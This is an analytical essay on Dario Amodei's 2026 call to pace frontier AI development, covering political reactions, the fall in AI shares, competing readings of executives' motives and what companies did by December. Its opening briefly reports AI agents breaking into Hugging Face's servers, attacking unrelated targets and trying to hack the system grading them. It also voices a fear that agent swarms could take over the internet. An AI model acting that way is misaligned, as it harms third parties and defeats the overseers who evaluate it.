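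Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was his alarm at the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

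He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
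3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Under pacing as Amodei defined it, companies could keep training models but would take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei also explained why he hadn't called for slower progress earlier. Campaigners had called for a pause in 2023, but he thought the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, just as experiments on bacteria would teach them little about human psychology. This argument is reasonable, and it explains his change of mind without reference to money. It is also convenient, because in 2023 Anthropic told investors that the companies leading in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead to catch.

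Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, posted "Dario is right". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) lists Google's leaders among supporters of a coordinated slowdown. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already publicly supported having the ability to slow down, according to a comment by Stephanie Chan, who signed the employees' statement in July.

### "Whoever wins AI wins"

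On Sunday, Donald Trump rejected the call for slower progress. He accepted that AI needed some regulation but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) also quotes Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who wanted some safety measures but didn't want the country to "lose our edge" over China.

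Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media described the proposed slowdown as an American containment strategy, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option.

Trump's reaction is good evidence that race rhetoric in Washington doesn't depend on AI companies asking for it. The heads of three leading American companies had called for slower progress, and he responded by invoking the race. Other businesses, especially chipmakers, still gain from his position, so his response doesn't rule out commercial influence, but it is evidence against the idea that officials repeat whatever the leading developers tell them.

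David Sacks, by then co-chairman of a White House advisory council, replied that the companies were setting the pace themselves. If they didn't want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it, he said, as Superville and Tang report. His reply is partly fair, since nobody was forcing Anthropic or OpenAI to hurry. But competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and Amodei had pointed out in his essay that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

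### What the fall in AI shares can show

Monday 14 September was the first trading day after the essay. Hopes for AI had been the main driver of share gains over the past year, according to AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026). The closing figures below come from Choe (2026), *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, for the Associated Press, except those for Micron and Intel, which come from 刘 (2026), *综述丨人工智能股大跌拖累美国股指走低*.

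| Share or index | Business | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Major investor in OpenAI | −10.7% |
| Intel | Chips | −5.6% |
| Micron | Memory chips | −5.3% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.4% |
| SpaceX | Rockets, satellites and AI | −2% |
| S&P 500 | Large American companies | −0.5% |
| Adobe | Software | +5.3% |
| Intuit | Tax and accounting software | +5.5% |
| Autodesk | Design software | +7.8% |

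To judge how much an announcement moved a share, economists subtract what the share would probably have done anyway. The usual estimate is the market's change multiplied by β, which measures how strongly the share normally follows the market:

unexplained change = change in the share − β × change in the market

If Nvidia normally moves twice as far as the market, a 0.5% fall in the S&P 500 accounts for one percentage point of its loss, and 2.4 points remain. (The value of two is only for illustration.)

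The remainder could still come from other news. Oil prices had risen, the yield on ten-year American government bonds briefly touched 5%, and traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that week at 88%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Higher interest rates make profits expected years from now worth less today, which hurts fast-growing companies most. But the bond yield ended the day at 4.98%, up from 4.96% on Friday, so the change in yield can't explain much.

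The rise in software shares is more persuasive evidence that investors expected slower AI progress. These shares had fallen earlier because investors worried that AI would take the companies' business, and they rose on the day chipmakers' shares fell. An expectation of slower progress explains that pattern better than higher oil prices and interest rates, which don't account for it. Investors had probably priced rapid progress into AI shares, and some of them now doubted it.

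The fall in SoftBank's shares is harder to interpret because Altman had both supported a slowdown and postponed a share sale from which SoftBank expected a great deal of cash. The postponement alone might have caused a heavy fall.

The size of a fall in the share price also can't show whether investors believed a slowdown would happen. Suppose a real slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by a third. If investors came to think one was ten percentage points more likely, the price should drop by about 3.3%, close to the actual fall. It should drop by the same amount if they became certain of a slowdown that would cut Nvidia's value by only 3.3%. By Monday, investors also knew that Trump opposed a slowdown.

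Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that some AI-related stocks rose on Monday morning. Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, though Amazon was down. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt companies that sell equipment for data centres much more than those that buy it. He said the buyers could stop building and "just digest what they have", so their revenue could keep growing while their spending fell. He compared this to Amazon, which generated far more cash after it cut back on building warehouses when the pandemic ended.

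This fits the contest model, in which competitors are better off when they all cut spending, while their suppliers lose. An executive whose company buys computing power could therefore call for a general slowdown without speaking against the company's interests.

The market's reaction shows that executives had a reason to talk about moving fast before September, but it doesn't show that they talked about a race for that reason. The incentive would have existed whether or not it influenced anyone. The reaction is also a single event. A better test would compare many statements about pace, including some made on days with little other news, and check whether suppliers' shares fell each time.

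### Five readings of the same statements

People who heard Amodei and Altman disagreed about their motives. The main readings lead to different predictions.

| Reading | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Sincere alarm | Executives accept costs before their rivals do, and keep to the message when it no longer helps them |
| Managing expectations before a listing | Warnings are vague, and fade once the shares are on sale |
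| An excuse to cut spending | Companies sign fewer contracts for computing |
| Freezing a lead | The leader asks for limits, and the companies behind it object |
| Inviting rules that burden rivals | The proposed rules match what the company already does |

**Managing expectations** fits Altman better than Amodei. The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards delaying its listing until 2027. According to Ma, a top consideration then was SpaceX, whose shares had jumped after its listing and then quickly tumbled. So Altman gave safety as a reason for something OpenAI was already inclined to do. He may have meant it, and he said he was happy to delay so that OpenAI could do what safety required. In a later interview, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he maintained that safety, not business pressure, should determine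 the company's pace. But the delay is weak evidence of what he would give up for safety, because he might have chosen it anyway. OpenAI also kept seeking private money, with a $30 billion round under discussion less than a month later.

Amodei took more of a risk, because he published the essay about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, when a fall in the price of AI shares could have reduced what buyers would pay. On 30 November, eleven days after trading began, he published a longer and more specific essay and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. A warning before a listing offers some protection against lawsuits, but if that had been his only purpose, he would have had little reason to go further once the shares were on sale.

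A cynic could still object that the public learned of the delay only after the shares were on sale. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" on the delay, which covered November to January. Anthropic had already warned in its prospectus that its support for regulation might slow its releases, but a general warning is less likely to lower the share price than a definite delay.

Calling for slower progress as **an excuse to cut spending** would make most sense for the cloud companies. David Wagner, a portfolio manager quoted by 刘, thought slower growth in AI spending might hurt profits but would probably leave companies with more cash, which would support their share prices. But the loudest calls in September came from Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX. Anthropic kept adding to its obligations afterwards, so there is no sign it wanted a way out of them.

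A cynic would most naturally explain Amodei's call for slower progress as an attempt to preserve Anthropic's lead. He wrote openly that a coordinated approach would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Musk and Altman's agreement is harder to explain this way, because both ran companies that were behind Anthropic. The contest model suggests they might have agreed for purely commercial reasons, since slowing down would save the followers money too.

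The agreement can't be taken for granted, because in the same model each company can expect to gain more if it keeps going while the others slow down. With four companies and a $1,000 billion prize, each expects to gain about $156 billion if all of them halve their spending. If only three do so, the fourth has a 40% chance of winning and expects to gain $212.5 billion. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, made a similar point about the real industry. He wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed, Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up, and that China wasn't slowing down. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly known as Zhipu, had raised another $5 billion that same weekend.

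Luria was sceptical. He thought that either everybody races or everybody agrees to slow down, and the companies had not announced that they would stop training. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," he told Roytburg. He was right about September, because Amodei hadn't offered to stop training and the only step Anthropic took alone was to let evaluators in.

**Inviting rules that burden rivals** is close to the view of Dave Karpf, who has long written about the manifestos of technology executives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, and agrees with him that commercial incentives can make AI's dangers worse. But he thinks Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's listing. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a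 newsletter about the article, Karpf adds that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned.

Karpf objects most strongly to the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf argues that those supervisors matter because a government sends them and can impose severe penalties, while evaluators whom Anthropic invites have no such power. He argues that if the evaluators earn far less than Anthropic's employees, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if the same investors pay them equally well, they won't be independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. He also thinks Amodei has consistently called only for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage.

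The criticism of the evaluators is strong, but Amodei had also called on governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, which is part of what Karpf thinks is missing. The claim about advantage looks weaker since the November essay, because someone who designed rules mainly to burden rivals would have left out the proposals that Mowshowitz quotes from it. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have complied with every rule. He would also let the government block the training of a dangerous model, a power that a company in the lead would probably face first.

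Sincere alarm explains more of Amodei's conduct than the other readings do, particularly after the listing. It explains Altman's less well, because his most visible decision had an ordinary business reason. Neither man's statements were fully against his own interest, since a general slowdown might have made both companies richer.

### The race framing that stayed

Amodei changed his mind about speed but kept all three parts of race framing: a rival, a lead and serious consequences for losing. In September he wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He wanted agreements with authoritarian governments only to the extent possible, and with serious attention to whether anyone could verify their compliance.

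Amodei (2026) was firmer in the follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he wrote that stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable" because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He restated his third step as cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz reports that Amodei endorsed three bills intended to restrain China.

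Company heads can consistently call for slower progress while still racing China if America's lead is long enough to use part of it for safety work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that it is. His group, the AI Futures Project, studies how AI might develop. It thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so any serious slowdown needs an agreement with China. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate. It would resume research only if the negotiations failed, and then as slowly as it could without losing to China. Even this group, which wants a pause and has no models to sell, treats losing to China as a serious danger.

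The September statements are not a clean test of whether executives had been talking about the race for money. If they had disowned the race and their companies had suffered for it, that would have been strong evidence that they hadn't. But they rejected only some of the urgency. Amodei's belief about authoritarian governments would lead to that position, and so would Anthropic's interest in keeping Chinese competitors short of chips.

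Amodei wrote that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make AI's risks more acute. He was describing what companies do, not why they call it a race, but it was unusual for a chief executive to write this while preparing to sell shares.

### What companies did by December

Behaviour changed in the eleven weeks after the first essay, though less than rhetoric did. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators. Amodei also credited the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with advocating similar steps across the industry. So Trump's administration moved some way towards Amodei's first proposal, although Trump had dismissed the calls for a slowdown. OpenAI's record with outsiders is less encouraging. Around the start of October, it fired the researcher who had been METR's technical contact, for reasons the two sides dispute.

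Coordination on pace had not got as far. Reviewing his three steps at the start of the November essay, Amodei mentioned the evaluators, the Accord and a hotline with China for reporting incidents, but no agreement among companies to slow down. He instead proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that American legislation had largely stalled and that Democrats would take control of both houses of Congress in January. According to the Axios headline for Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails.

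The delay in training was the clearest change. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei still described a race when he announced it. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" in "a race" whose leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

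By those figures, six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between about an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. But Anthropic's researchers can keep working on better methods during the delay. Lifland estimates that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. If he is right, Anthropic gave up much less than six weeks of its lead, but the delay also improved safety much less than its length suggests. Anthropic could still lose customers if its next product arrives late.

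Anthropic also began experimenting with a fourteen-day wait before using a significantly better model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require sixty to ninety days. Lifland predicts that a fourteen-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it as progress sped up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The legal requirement would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Commenting on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety, which he counted among its costly actions.

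Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing models. OpenAI delayed Astra only briefly, and by mid-November it had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the same month (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). These releases didn't break any promise, because pacing as Amodei defined it allows new models once they are safe enough. But customers comparing the two companies' products in November would have seen little sign that either was slowing down.

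Anthropic didn't buy less computing either. Its listed obligations rose by about $5.5 billion between two filings eight days apart in November. It could use the extra capacity to serve customers instead of training better models, so the contracts don't show that it intends to ignore its own advice. But they commit it to paying for growth well into the next decade, whatever pace the industry agrees on.
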